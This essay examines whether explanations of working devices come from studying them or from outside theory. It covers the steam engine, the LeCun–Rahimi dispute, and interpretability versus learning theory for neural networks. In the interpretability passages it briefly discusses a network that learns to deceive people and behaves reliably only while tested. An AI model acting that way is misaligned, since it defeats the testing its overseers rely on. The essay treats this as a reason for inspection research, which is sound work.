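# Did past scientific explanations come from taking the device apart or from outside theory, and what does that suggest for AI?

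## What the question asks and how to judge a case

People have often used a device or treatment successfully for decades, sometimes centuries, before anyone could explain why it worked. Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines in the early 1700s, but *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) dates the development of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, to between the 1820s and the 1860s. Aspirin, vaccines and anaesthetics were also used successfully before anyone understood them. All of these are artifacts in the broad sense of things people make or use that work. The explanation of an artifact may come from people who studied the thing itself, from science that others had developed for unrelated reasons, or from some exchange between the two. AI researchers now have a practical interest in which of these is usual, because nobody can fully explain how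 their most capable systems work.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and his co-author Ben Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading conference on machine learning (building programs that learn from examples). Rahimi used the acceptance speech to criticise the field, saying "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that practitioners had accumulated working tricks that few of them could explain.

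Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, was a pioneer of neural networks, the learning programs at issue. Within days he replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. In the history of technology, he wrote, "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He gave five examples: the lens and the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. The reason, he argued, is that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes practically important.

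LeCun thought the complaint was dangerous as well as mistaken. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would settle on a good answer, although in practice it did. He compared preferring methods with good theory over methods with good results to looking for lost keys under the street light. He also said that blaming engineers for the missing theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

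Rahimi conceded a good deal in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wrote, "Math for math's sake won't help," and agreed that alchemical work was valuable because it fixed immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, small enough that a newcomer could learn from them. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", that is, controlled experiments like those a physicist runs on a complex system. They had meant "alchemy" as a name for a method that produces practical results. A third contribution, the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, conceded LeCun's point for anyone who wants to find the keys, but added that someone who wants to understand the terrain has good reason to start where the light is.

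Nobody in the exchange disputed that the networks had come first. Rahimi and Recht, by their own description, seemed to be asking more for careful study of the working networks than for a theory from outside.

### Order in time and source

LeCun's 2017 claim is about whether the device or the theory came first. Even if it were always true, it would leave open where each theory came from. Sailors steered by magnetised needles for centuries before physicists developed the modern explanation of why iron stays magnetised, which fits LeCun's claim. But that explanation relies on electron spin, a property physicists proposed in the 1920s to account for the light that atoms emit, rather than one they found by taking compasses apart.

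Less than a year later, LeCun made a different claim with almost the same examples. In the closing slides of his lecture *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that "Sciences are born from the study of technological artifacts" and listed pairs such as the telescope and optics, and the steam engine and thermodynamics. This claim is about where the theories came from, so it needs evidence that the people who built each theory got it by studying the device, which a list of dates cannot provide. On the same slide, LeCun allowed that science drives technology too. At Harvard in 2019, he went back to the weaker claim, arguing that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics, according to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019).

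Other writers blur the two claims, usually through their choice of verb. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit steam engines with "motivating" thermodynamics, which is more than coming first but less than supplying the ideas. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a column that sides with LeCun, describes mathematical laws slowly emerging from practical considerations, which suggests that the engine builders' experience supplied the content. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that for complex systems of this sort "practice necessarily precedes theory, and may permanently outpace it". One of its examples is Watt's indifference to thermodynamics. But thermodynamics did arrive, so the example supports "precedes" but not "permanently". Whether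 LeCun's five devices are a fair sample of technology is a separate problem.

Three terms help to keep the matter straight.

Inspection is the study of a working artifact by measuring it, opening it, or disabling its parts to see what changes. For example, someone can explain part of how an alarm clock works by opening it, tracing the gears, and removing the hammer to find that the alarm goes silent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps that apply equally to an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The investigator breaks the object into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests those hypotheses. If a test fails, the investigator goes back to divide the object differently or revise the hypotheses.

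Outside theory consists of concepts or laws that people developed to answer other questions and later used to explain the artifact. For example, electron spin is outside theory for a refrigerator magnet.

A theory of the class explains every artifact of a kind by abstracting from any one design. The law of the lever is an example. A lever balances when weight times distance from the pivot is equal on both sides, so a child of 30 kilograms sitting two metres out balances an adult of 60 kilograms sitting one metre out. The same law covers crowbars and wheelbarrows, whatever they are made of. "Theory of the class" describes how widely an explanation applies, and its concepts may have come from measuring real levers or from somewhere else. Much of the disagreement over the steam engine depends on this distinction between scope and origin, because Sadi Carnot, the French engineer whose work of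 1824 began thermodynamics, wanted principles for all heat engines and not just one.

### Working, explaining and improving

Making a thing work, explaining it and improving it are separate achievements, and people manage them in various orders. The first can be mistaken for the second, as happened with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing from one stage of a neural network to the next. Its success lent credit to an explanation that nobody had properly tested. The technique supposedly fixed "internal covariate shift", roughly, the way the numbers reaching each stage keep drifting while the earlier stages are still learning. Rahimi and Recht knew of this explanation when they admired the technique in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, but said they did not understand why it worked. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt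 pointed out that the explanation had begun as speculation and that a later paper repeated it as well known. Steinhardt admitted to doing similar things in his own papers.

Improving a device does not require explaining how it works either. Watt made the steam engine far better without thermodynamics. But trial and error could not answer Carnot's question of "whether the possible improvements in steam-engines have an assignable limit". However many better engines a tinkerer builds, he needs a theory to know whether he is close to the best one possible.

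In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen distinguishes between being able to predict what a system will do, explain it, and run it reliably. Engineers can make a system reliable through testing and monitoring alone. Medicine has long worked with only partial accounts of its mechanisms, as Nguyen notes, and people don't call it alchemy for that reason. An empirical law, meaning a measured regularity that predicts well but doesn't show what produces it, can also be very useful.

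### Four questions for each case

"Did the explanation come from the artifact?" is too broad to answer clearly, because one person may point to what got the theorists interested and another to the equations they used. It breaks down into four questions.

1. What raised the problem? LeCun's remark about theorists and practical importance belongs under this heading. So does the judgement in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that thermodynamics was arguably the first branch of physics deliberately motivated by the wish to optimise an existing technology.

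2. Where did the explaining concepts come from? Every concept has ancestors, and anyone who goes back far enough will find an outside source for everything. A workable rule is to ask what the people who introduced the concept were trying to explain at the time. If it was the artifact, the concept counts as a product of studying it.

3. On what did investigators make the decisive observations? They may have observed the artifact, a simplified model of it, or something else altogether, such as an animal, a chemical in a flask or the light from a heated gas.

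4. Did the explanation improve the artifact, or predict something about it that nobody had yet seen? A story that someone fits to the facts afterwards can sound convincing, as internal covariate shift did. New predictions and better designs are harder to get by luck.

The second and third questions matter most for deciding where an explanation came from. It came from inspection if both answers lead back to the artifact, and from outside theory if both lead elsewhere. Many cases will be mixed, with borrowed concepts and observations made on the artifact itself, or the reverse. Enthusiasts for artifacts most often answer the first question in place of the second, but a puzzle about engines can lead a physicist to read theory as easily as to examine an engine. The fourth question has no bearing on source, but it rules out explanations that don't explain anything.

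### Neural networks and the two ways of studying them

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Networks today have between millions and trillions of them, according to Nguyen. A network is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1, a unit produces 1 + 3 = 4. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −2 and the unit would give zero. A network that classifies images takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number and outputs one number for "car", another for "plane" and so on.

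Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training sets them, by showing the network examples and nudging the weights whenever the output is wrong. The usual rule is

W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

where W is a weight, L measures the error, ∂L/∂W is the slope of the error as that weight changes, and η (eta) is a small number that controls the size of the step. Suppose a unit has a single weight of 0.5, receives an input of 2 and ought to produce 3. It produces 1, and if L is the square of the miss, the error is 4. The slope works out at −8, so with η at 0.1 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.3. The output is now 2.6 and the error has dropped to 0.16. Training repeats this for every weight, over an enormous number of examples. LeCun compares it to walking down a mountain in fog, always taking the steepest way down, in the hope of reaching the village in the valley.

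The makers of a network therefore choose only the conditions that shape it, which Simon and colleagues list as the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the task that defines the error, and the learning rule. Researchers can record every weight and every intermediate number at any moment, so Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. The clockmaker knew what the hammer was for because he had put it there, but a developer of a neural network designs the training process and, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, almost never understands the mechanisms that training produces.

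Two research programmes try to supply the missing explanation. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a trained network for the parts that produce its behaviour. These parts include features, which are the things a network represents internally, and circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that carry out a computation. In a network that recognises vehicles, one feature might respond to wheels and another to windows, and a circuit might combine them to identify a car. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when investigators can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal, such as controlling it. This standard is close to the fourth question above.

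Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems learn from data. Simon and colleagues summarise its early questions as which functions a simple model can represent and when a model trained on limited examples will do well on new ones. LeCun (2016) illustrated the second question in a lecture by asking whether a machine trained on many tables, chairs, dogs and cars will recognise ones it has never seen. Theorists found good answers for simple models, but large networks do better than those answers can guarantee. More recently, theorists have therefore studied the course of training itself, and Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a quantitative theory of it. They compare this programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

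*Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, *Science*, 2018) makes a similar distinction between two complaints about AI. The alchemy complaint is that researchers do not know why some learning methods work and others fail, which learning theory addresses. The interpretability complaint is that nobody can tell how a particular system reached its conclusion, which is a problem for people who examine the inside of trained networks.

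Mechanistic interpretability fits well enough under inspection, but learning theory is a poor fit for outside theory, because learning theorists mostly want a theory of the class, covering all networks that people train in a certain way, and they test their equations on real networks as well as toy ones. Some of their tools did come from outside, for example from statistical physics. But interpretability researchers have borrowed too, taking some of their methods from neuroscientists who were trying to find circuits in the brain.

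## Three answers and the arguments for them

Historians and economists argued for decades about where technical knowledge comes from before AI researchers took an interest. Some hold that people come to understand artifacts mainly by using and studying them. Others hold that it comes from science that already existed or was developing independently. A third group thinks that practice and theory contribute to each other. Most of these writers wanted to explain innovation or advise governments on research spending, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to explaining a particular device.

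### The case for inspection

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, thought that scholars gave craftsmen too little credit. He named a 1983 lecture "Of Sealing Wax and String" after the cheap materials experimenters once used to build their apparatus. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*, the lecture was about the unsung geniuses "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. John Lienhard, an engineer who drew on it for a radio essay, wrote that "Science rises in the realm of the senses." In Price's view, a new instrument shows people things that no theory had led them to expect, and the theory follows. Galileo's telescope is a standard example, since nobody had predicted that Jupiter had moons.

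But scientists can learn facts from an instrument without learning how it works. Galileo learned a good deal about Jupiter from his telescope, but very little about refraction. Price's argument supports the claim that craft produces many of the decisive observations in science. It gives less support to the claim that people learned why telescopes work by studying telescopes.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked a related question in "How Exogenous Is Science?", an essay on how far forces outside the economy determine science. He concluded that science depends on industry much more than economists had assumed. Industry accumulates knowledge of what works, often without knowing why, and gives scientists both things to explain and the means to investigate them. Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, summarised this view in a passage that Klein quotes in *More on the Linear Model of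 Science and Technology* (2015). Mokyr wrote that technology provides pure research with "its instruments and much of its agenda", and that engineers often did things scientists had declared impossible. *The Value of Models* (2003) reports a talk that year in which Rosenberg argued that American science and technology had responded especially strongly to market forces in the twentieth century.

Rosenberg's target was the "linear model", in which basic science leads to applied science and applied science leads to technology. In 1991 he wrote that "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead", a line reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022). But he still saw "no reason to doubt" that an industrial civilisation depends on research in the long run, as he wrote in a 1993 paper excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020). He complained that people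 overlook how often new technologies emerge without recent scientific findings. Because he specified "recent" findings, his point covers an engineer who relies on fifty-year-old physics as well as one who relies on no physics.

A defender of inspection needs to show that devices supplied concepts, not only questions and instruments. The philosopher Dudley Shapere comes closer to this claim in *Building on What We Have Learned* (1998), where he wrote that many scientific ideas are "easily seen as having developed from technological innovations". He does not offer this as a law of history, because he thinks the relation between science and technology has changed over time.

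The best-known slogan for this side is "Science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science." Books of quotations attribute it to Lawrence Joseph Henderson, an American physiologist who died in 1942. In *Science owes more to the steam engine*, Today in Science History looked for the origin and could not find one. The earliest printing it identifies is in Charles Gillispie's *The Edge of Objectivity* (1960), which calls the remark famous and gives no source. Other books date it to 1917, also without a source. Some versions replace the first "science" with "thermodynamics", which makes the claim much easier to defend.

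Eugene Ferguson, a historian of technology, thought the saying fit the steam engine particularly badly. In Newcomen's engine, steam condenses inside a cylinder and the weight of the atmosphere pushes the piston down into the partial vacuum. Ferguson argued in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* that Newcomen could build it only because Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and others had then found ways to make that pressure do work. Ferguson granted that nobody clearly understood how the engine used heat until about 1860. The engine therefore drew on the science of atmospheric pressure and contributed to the science of heat, and the saying gives no way to compare the two contributions.

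The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the point more carefully in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). According to *Single Idea 24503*, a summary on Philosophy Ideas, she argues that engineers invented steam engines without a scientific theory, that thermodynamics grew out of a desire to improve them, and that it later became a theory of energy in all things. The entry objects that Faraday's generators and motors grew out of earlier theory, and doubts that technology drives cosmology. Those are fair objections to a general rule, but they don't challenge her account of the steam engine.

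Among AI researchers, Chris Olah has done most to make the case for inspection. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study a neural network as a natural scientist would, "perhaps similar to an organism in biology". Their precedents are instruments that let people see in finer detail. Microscopes revealed cells, X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA, and in both cases a new field of science followed. They had spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons (the simple units of a network), mainly in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, and they drew up three claims that they described as speculative:

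- Features are the basic units of a network.
- Features connect to form circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Olah and colleagues modelled this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, and Olah and colleagues mention it to show that a bold claim can be useful even if it turns out to be false.

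Olah and colleagues argue for working on such a small scale because it makes claims easier to test. A whole network is so complicated that almost any general statement about its behaviour is hard to check. A statement about a small circuit is easier to check, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They hope that researchers can eventually break statements about the whole network down into statements about circuits. To colleagues who find the work too qualitative, they reply that the discovery of cells was qualitative too, and that microscopes languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he had seen through one.

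Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a practical justification for the same programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers cannot predict the inner structure of a network, and he worries that a network could learn to deceive people. Tests of its outward behaviour would then be unreliable evidence, because the network could deceive the testers too. Amodei therefore wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find faults in a particular model. He expected it within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

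This is an argument that inspection would be valuable if it worked, and Amodei has to rely on recent results to claim that it will. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor disputes that inspection is even needed. In VentureBeat's *The Interpretable AI Playbook*, he warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. People judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably under real conditions. This is a good reply for ordinary uses, but a weaker one for the case that troubles Amodei most, where a model behaves reliably only while someone is testing it.

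### The case for outside theory

Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, directed his country's scientific research during the Second World War. In 1945 he sent the President a report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which argued that the government should pay for basic research, or research without a practical aim. Bush reasoned that new products depend on new principles, which basic research supplies. Wartime engineers had mostly applied knowledge that scientists had accumulated before the war. He called this stock "scientific capital", and a country that stops adding to it will eventually have nothing new to apply. According to ArtsJournal's *From Where Do We Get Technology?*, the dominant view after the war was that technology was "nothing more than applied science".

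Bush was explaining where new devices come from, but his argument can be extended to devices that already work and that nobody understands. Often nobody can explain such a device because it depends on some fact about nature that is not yet known. That fact can be hard to find by studying the device itself, because too many other things are going on inside it. For example, the effects of electron spin are easier to isolate in the light from atoms than in a compass.

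Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, takes the stronger position that a device won't work properly until the theory exists. In a written conversation in late 2021, he and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI could invent molecular machinery through shallow pattern-matching or would first have to think of new abstract concepts, and both used engines as evidence. Ngo said that a car has thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and that the deep principles governing engines were not very important for building the early ones. Yudkowsky answered that this was "not historically true at all". He said people had to understand quantities of heat and how it flows before steam engines would work, and "it didn't happen until the math was there". He allowed that a mechanic can work on an engine without a physics degree, provided that someone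 else designed it around principles that somebody had already found.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is wrong. According to Ferguson, Newcomen had an engine working near Birmingham in 1712, more than a century before Carnot's work. The claim is more plausible if it refers to Watt's engine and the measurements of heat that the Scottish chemist Joseph Black had made by then, although historians disagree about how much Watt owed to Black. Even then, it would be a claim about building engines and would not settle whether the people who worked out the mathematics of heat got their ideas from engines.

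But Yudkowsky's underlying point doesn't depend on the steam engine. He expected anyone who designed molecular machines to need equations or other concepts that did not yet exist. He argued that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had no such concepts and could not invent them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive. He had conceded something similar a few minutes earlier, when he said that tinkering will produce a better plow but "you'd never get relativity just by tinkering".

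Yudkowsky is not against looking inside things, either. Later in the conversation, he describes a watch whose second and minute hands might seem unrelated until someone opens the case and sees that they share a battery and a timing mechanism.

Hardly anyone in AI defends relying on outside theory alone. The closest approach starts from hypotheses about the brain. One old hypothesis is that the brain's sensory systems encode their input in a way that reduces repetition. Neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike, so an efficient code would concentrate on the places where they differ, such as edges. The visual cortex contains cells that respond to edges, and image-recognition networks contain units that do the same. Simon and colleagues remark that some predictions from neuroscience seem to hold "suspiciously well" in neural networks. Work that borrows from statistical physics, which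 goes back to the 1980s, is another example of using outside theory.

More often, people who prefer theory argue for it in general, wherever its concepts come from. They can start with how many parts a model has. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He imagines having the complete list and asks, "So what?" He is asking about its practical value, but a theorist can also ask whether the list would help us understand the model. A description of every tree on a mountain would not explain why the trees stop at a certain height.

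The list would also go out of date. Olah and colleagues admit that if different networks turn out to have different parts, researchers would have to choose a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

General laws would avoid both problems. Simon and colleagues reason that when many different networks behave alike, the cause should lie mainly in what they have in common, so explaining the shared behaviour should be simpler than explaining any one network. They cite image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The similarity is unlikely to come from a detail of any one architecture.

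They compare this kind of theory to the use of the Reynolds number in the study of fluids. For a liquid in a pipe,

Re = ρvD/μ

where ρ is the liquid's density, v its speed, D the width of the pipe and μ the liquid's viscosity, or thickness. The flow is usually smooth when the number is below about 2,000 and turbulent when it is above about 4,000. Water that moves at 5 centimetres a second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000, so it flows smoothly. At 40 centimetres a second the number is about 8,000 and the water churns. Engineers would find it extremely difficult to calculate the path of every swirl, but they can tell in advance whether there will be swirls, and the same formula works for oil in a much larger pipe.

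Such laws may not cover what a user most wants to know. Two networks that obey the same general laws might still differ in whether they have learned to deceive people, whereas two pipes with the same Reynolds number are alike in the respect that matters to a plumber. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

### The case for an exchange

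Mokyr's own account includes both practice and theory. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is beliefs about how nature behaves, whether found in a physics textbook or held by an experienced craftsman. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for doing something, such as a recipe. Every technique relies on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. At minimum, this is only the knowledge that the technique works.

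People can use a technique for centuries while knowing little about why it works, but they have trouble improving it. A baker who knows only the recipe has to guess why her dough fails to rise in January. If she knows that yeast is alive and slows down in the cold, she will move the bowl closer to the oven. People who know why a technique works can better judge which changes are worth trying, and working techniques in turn give investigators new facts and better instruments. Mokyr argues that this loop became strong enough to sustain itself around the time of the Industrial Revolution, and that this is why growth continued, whereas earlier bursts of invention had died out.

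Donald Stokes, a political scientist, reached a similar view through research policy. He thought Bush had been wrong to place basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it has a use in view. The physicist Niels Bohr sought to understand the structure of the atom with no particular use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted useful devices and did not pursue the deeper science. Louis Pasteur sought both understanding and practical use when he studied fermentation and disease.

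Stokes classified researchers by their aims, so his scheme doesn't settle where their ideas came from. It does show that research with a practical purpose can be deep, which weakens one common reason for thinking that deep explanations have to come from outside theory.

A weakness of the exchange idea is that it fits almost any case, since most technologies and sciences have influenced each other in some way. It becomes testable only if someone says what went in each direction. *Relationship between Science and Technology* begins to do this. In its account, science supplies technology with trained people and the knowledge needed to judge a new technology's effects on society, among other things. Technology supplies science with novel questions, which also help to justify the money spent on answering them. The article rates this second influence as "of at least equal importance".

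Simon and colleagues do the same for AI. Their general precedent is flight. People developed airplanes through trial and error, with some inspiration from nature, and this helped motivate aerodynamic theory. The theory then led to better airplanes and a better understanding of how birds fly. They expect a similar exchange for neural networks between learning mechanics (the physics) and mechanistic interpretability (the biology). A further level, which they compare to psychology, covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

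They think neither of the two lower levels could replace the other, because interpretability researchers deal with meanings, which are hard to express in equations. They point out that it is very hard to write a formula that separates dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel, and that people invented deep learning to get around this sort of difficulty.

What theorists could give interpretability researchers is, to begin with, a check on their assumptions. Simon and colleagues list four:

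| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Linear representability | Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. |
| Locality | Features and circuits sit in identifiable places within the network. |
| Sparsity | Any one feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. |
| Compositionality | Complicated computations are combinations of simpler ones. |

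Interpretability researchers rely on these assumptions to find and isolate parts, and a mathematical theory might show when they hold. It might also explain how the parts form during training. Simon and colleagues compare this to evolution, since biologists often make sense of an organ by asking how it evolved.

In the other direction, interpretability researchers give theorists specific phenomena to explain. One example is the "induction head", a component of language models that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came next. Theorists have since modeled how such components arise. So far the exchange looks rather one-sided, since Simon and colleagues cite several pieces of theory that followed discoveries inside networks but still list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem.

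### Where the three answers conflict

Much of this is compatible. Bush's followers can agree that industry raises questions for scientists, and Rosenberg agreed that industry needs science in the long run. The disagreement over where concepts come from is harder to settle, and interpretability is an awkward case for all sides. Interpretability researchers study the artifact directly, but one of them, Lee Sharkey, argues that they imported most of their ideas. According to Jang's summary of his analysis in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, they took the idea that networks represent things in the world from computational neuroscience and earlier research on artificial networks. They also took from these fields the idea that a representation can be spread over many neurons, with simpler features in the early layers and more abstract ones later.

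Sharkey considers this inheritance somewhat unfortunate, because neuroscientists had not made enormous progress with these ideas. Many of the ideas were introduced to explain brains, so they are outside theory for artificial networks. But some of them came from probing brains, so this outside theory came partly from inspecting a different system.

People also disagree about whether an investigator can recognise the parts of an unfamiliar object without a theory of what to look for. Olah and colleagues, who think it is possible, have a good example. They found units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and to smooth areas on the other. They had not expected these units, which turned out to be a sensible way to detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. Hooke, too, drew cells in 1665 without any theory of them, but he did not know that living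 things in general are made of cells, which Schwann proposed 174 years later.

Other parts of a network have been harder to pick out. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which suggests that single neurons are sometimes the wrong unit. Researchers then adopted sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Amodei says this technique came from signal processing. The list depends on the autoencoder's size. A medium-sized one might find a feature for dogs, a larger one separate features for poodles and golden retrievers, and a still larger one a feature for wet golden retrievers. Jang reports that this splitting has no natural stopping point. Researchers have not found the right list by looking further, but a theory of what counts as a part might identify it.

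The instruments that defenders of inspection admire also rely heavily on theory. X-ray crystallography produces a pattern of spots, and researchers need the physics of diffraction to work out the arrangement of atoms from it. MRI depends on a magnetic property of atomic nuclei that physicists were measuring in the 1930s and 1940s for reasons unrelated to medicine.

People disagree about whether a law without a mechanism explains anything, partly because they disagree about what "explain" means. The main example in AI is scaling laws, which are empirical laws that relate a network's error to its size, its data or the computation used in training. In a simple case, the error falls by the same proportion each time the network becomes ten times larger. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws. Under Boyle's law, a gas squeezed into half the space at the same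 temperature has twice the pressure, and an engineer can use the law without knowing about molecules.

Jang is less satisfied because scaling laws drive enormous spending but rest on straight lines on a graph "without theoretical foundations". Simon and colleagues do not really disagree, since they consider predicting the steepness of those lines an open problem. A scaling law can explain why one network makes fewer errors than a smaller one of the same design, but it does not explain why errors fall at that particular rate or identify a cause inside the network.

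Finally, history may not be much of a guide to AI. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", while LeCun's examples imply that it is normal. LeCun has the stronger case about the lack of understanding itself, since doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked. But a machine whose parts nobody designed may be new.

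In another respect, AI researchers are much better placed than anyone who studied engines or drugs. They can read every number in a network, yet they still have to do experiments to find out what the numbers do. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, whom Jang quotes, call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason.

The choice between seeking a general theory and taking networks apart depends a good deal on how similar networks are. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of similarity, a couple of simple features that appeared in several image-recognition networks. In 2026 Simon and colleagues cited many studies that found similar internal representations in different networks, including similarities between language and vision models. They caution that the apparent resemblance depends crucially on how researchers measure it. If it is real, a single theory might cover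 neural networks as thermodynamics covers heat engines; otherwise, researchers may have to take each new model apart from the beginning.

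## Heat engines: did the ideas of thermodynamics come from the engine?

Almost everyone in this dispute has used the steam engine as evidence. LeCun thinks thermodynamics grew out of the engine, while Yudkowsky thinks engines had to wait for the mathematics of heat. The case is easier to check than most because Watt, Carnot and Thomson wrote down what they knew and what they were trying to find out.

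### Newcomen's waste and Watt's measurements

After each downstroke of Newcomen's engine, the weight of the pump rods, at the far end of a rocking beam, pulled the piston back up while fresh steam filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam for the next stroke, but it also chilled the cylinder. Much of the next charge of steam condensed on the cold walls and did no work. In 1772 the engineer John Smeaton built a large Newcomen engine with many refinements, but *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* (Baracca, 2023) gives its efficiency, the share of the heat that becomes work, as only about 1 per cent.

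In 1763 the University of Glasgow, where James Watt made scientific instruments, asked him to repair a small model of a Newcomen engine. By Baracca's account, he found that the model used about four times as much steam at each stroke as the cylinder could hold, so roughly three-quarters of the steam was only warming the cylinder. A small engine wastes a larger share of its steam this way than a large one because its cylinder has more wall area relative to its volume. Halving every length reduces the wall area to a quarter but the volume to an eighth.

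In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, an account from his old age, Watt listed the experiments he had done. He had compared the heat capacities of iron, copper and some kinds of wood with that of water, and the volume of steam with that of the water it came from. He also measured how much water a pound of coal would boil away and how the pressure of steam rises with its temperature. On a small engine with a wooden cylinder six inches across, he measured how much steam each stroke used and how much cold water it took to condense it. Only these last two are measurements of an engine at work. In the other experiments, Watt studied steam, fuel and materials in general to understand one machine.

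Watt found that a little steam could heat a surprising amount of cold water. Baffled, he asked Joseph Black, a chemist at the university, who explained latent heat to him. Water absorbs a great deal of heat as it boils, without getting hotter, and steam gives this heat back when it condenses. Carnot later put the amount at 550 units per kilogram, where one unit warms a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. A kilogram of steam at 100 °C therefore gives up 550 units as it condenses and 60 more as it cools to 40 °C. Cooling it this far with water at 10 °C takes about 20 kilograms of water, while cooling a kilogram of boiling water to the same temperature takes only two.

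Many writers have said that Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat led Watt to his improvement of the steam engine. This claim goes back to John Robison, a Scottish scientist and friend of Watt's, who described Watt in an encyclopaedia article as Black's "pupil and intimate friend". Robison later wrote that Watt had professed to owe his improvements to Black's teaching. Black also said in his lectures that his discovery had suggested the improvement to Watt.

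Watt denied all this. He wrote that he had never attended Black's lectures and that Robison had been out of Scotland for four years at the time. He said latent heat was useful for working out how much cold water to inject, but it "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made in the engine".

Watt traced his improvements to two simpler facts. Steam condenses on anything cold, as anyone who had used a still could see. And in a vacuum, water boils at less than 100 °F (38 °C), as William Cullen and other experimenters had found. To get a good vacuum, an engine builder has to cool the cylinder below that temperature on every stroke, because any warmer water inside will boil and fill the space with vapour again. But to save steam, he has to keep the cylinder hot. Watt's solution, which he patented in 1769, was to let the steam rush into a separate vessel, the condenser, and cool it there,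 so that the cylinder could stay as hot as the steam. With this and his later improvements, according to Baracca, Watt's engines burned about 75 per cent less fuel than equivalent Newcomen engines.

Watt's denial deserves considerable weight, because the two facts he cites are enough to explain the invention without latent heat. But he was writing some fifty years later and had a reputation to protect. In his defence, he quotes Black's statement for a patent trial in 1796–7, which calls Watt the "sole inventor" of the improvement. The statement settles who invented the condenser, but not what made him think of it. Even on Watt's own account, one of the two facts came from laboratory work by Cullen, who had not been studying engines.

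Engineering and the science of heat were not separate subjects in Watt's circle, although the argument over his debt to Black also assumes that they were. Watt and his Scottish friends treated the study of heat and steam as part of chemistry, and there is a good case that they regarded the condenser as a chemical invention. In the early nineteenth century heat moved from chemistry to physics, and later writers saw Watt as an engineer who dabbled in chemistry. If this reading is right, his experiments on steam were both chemistry and engine research, so it makes little sense to ask which deserves the credit.

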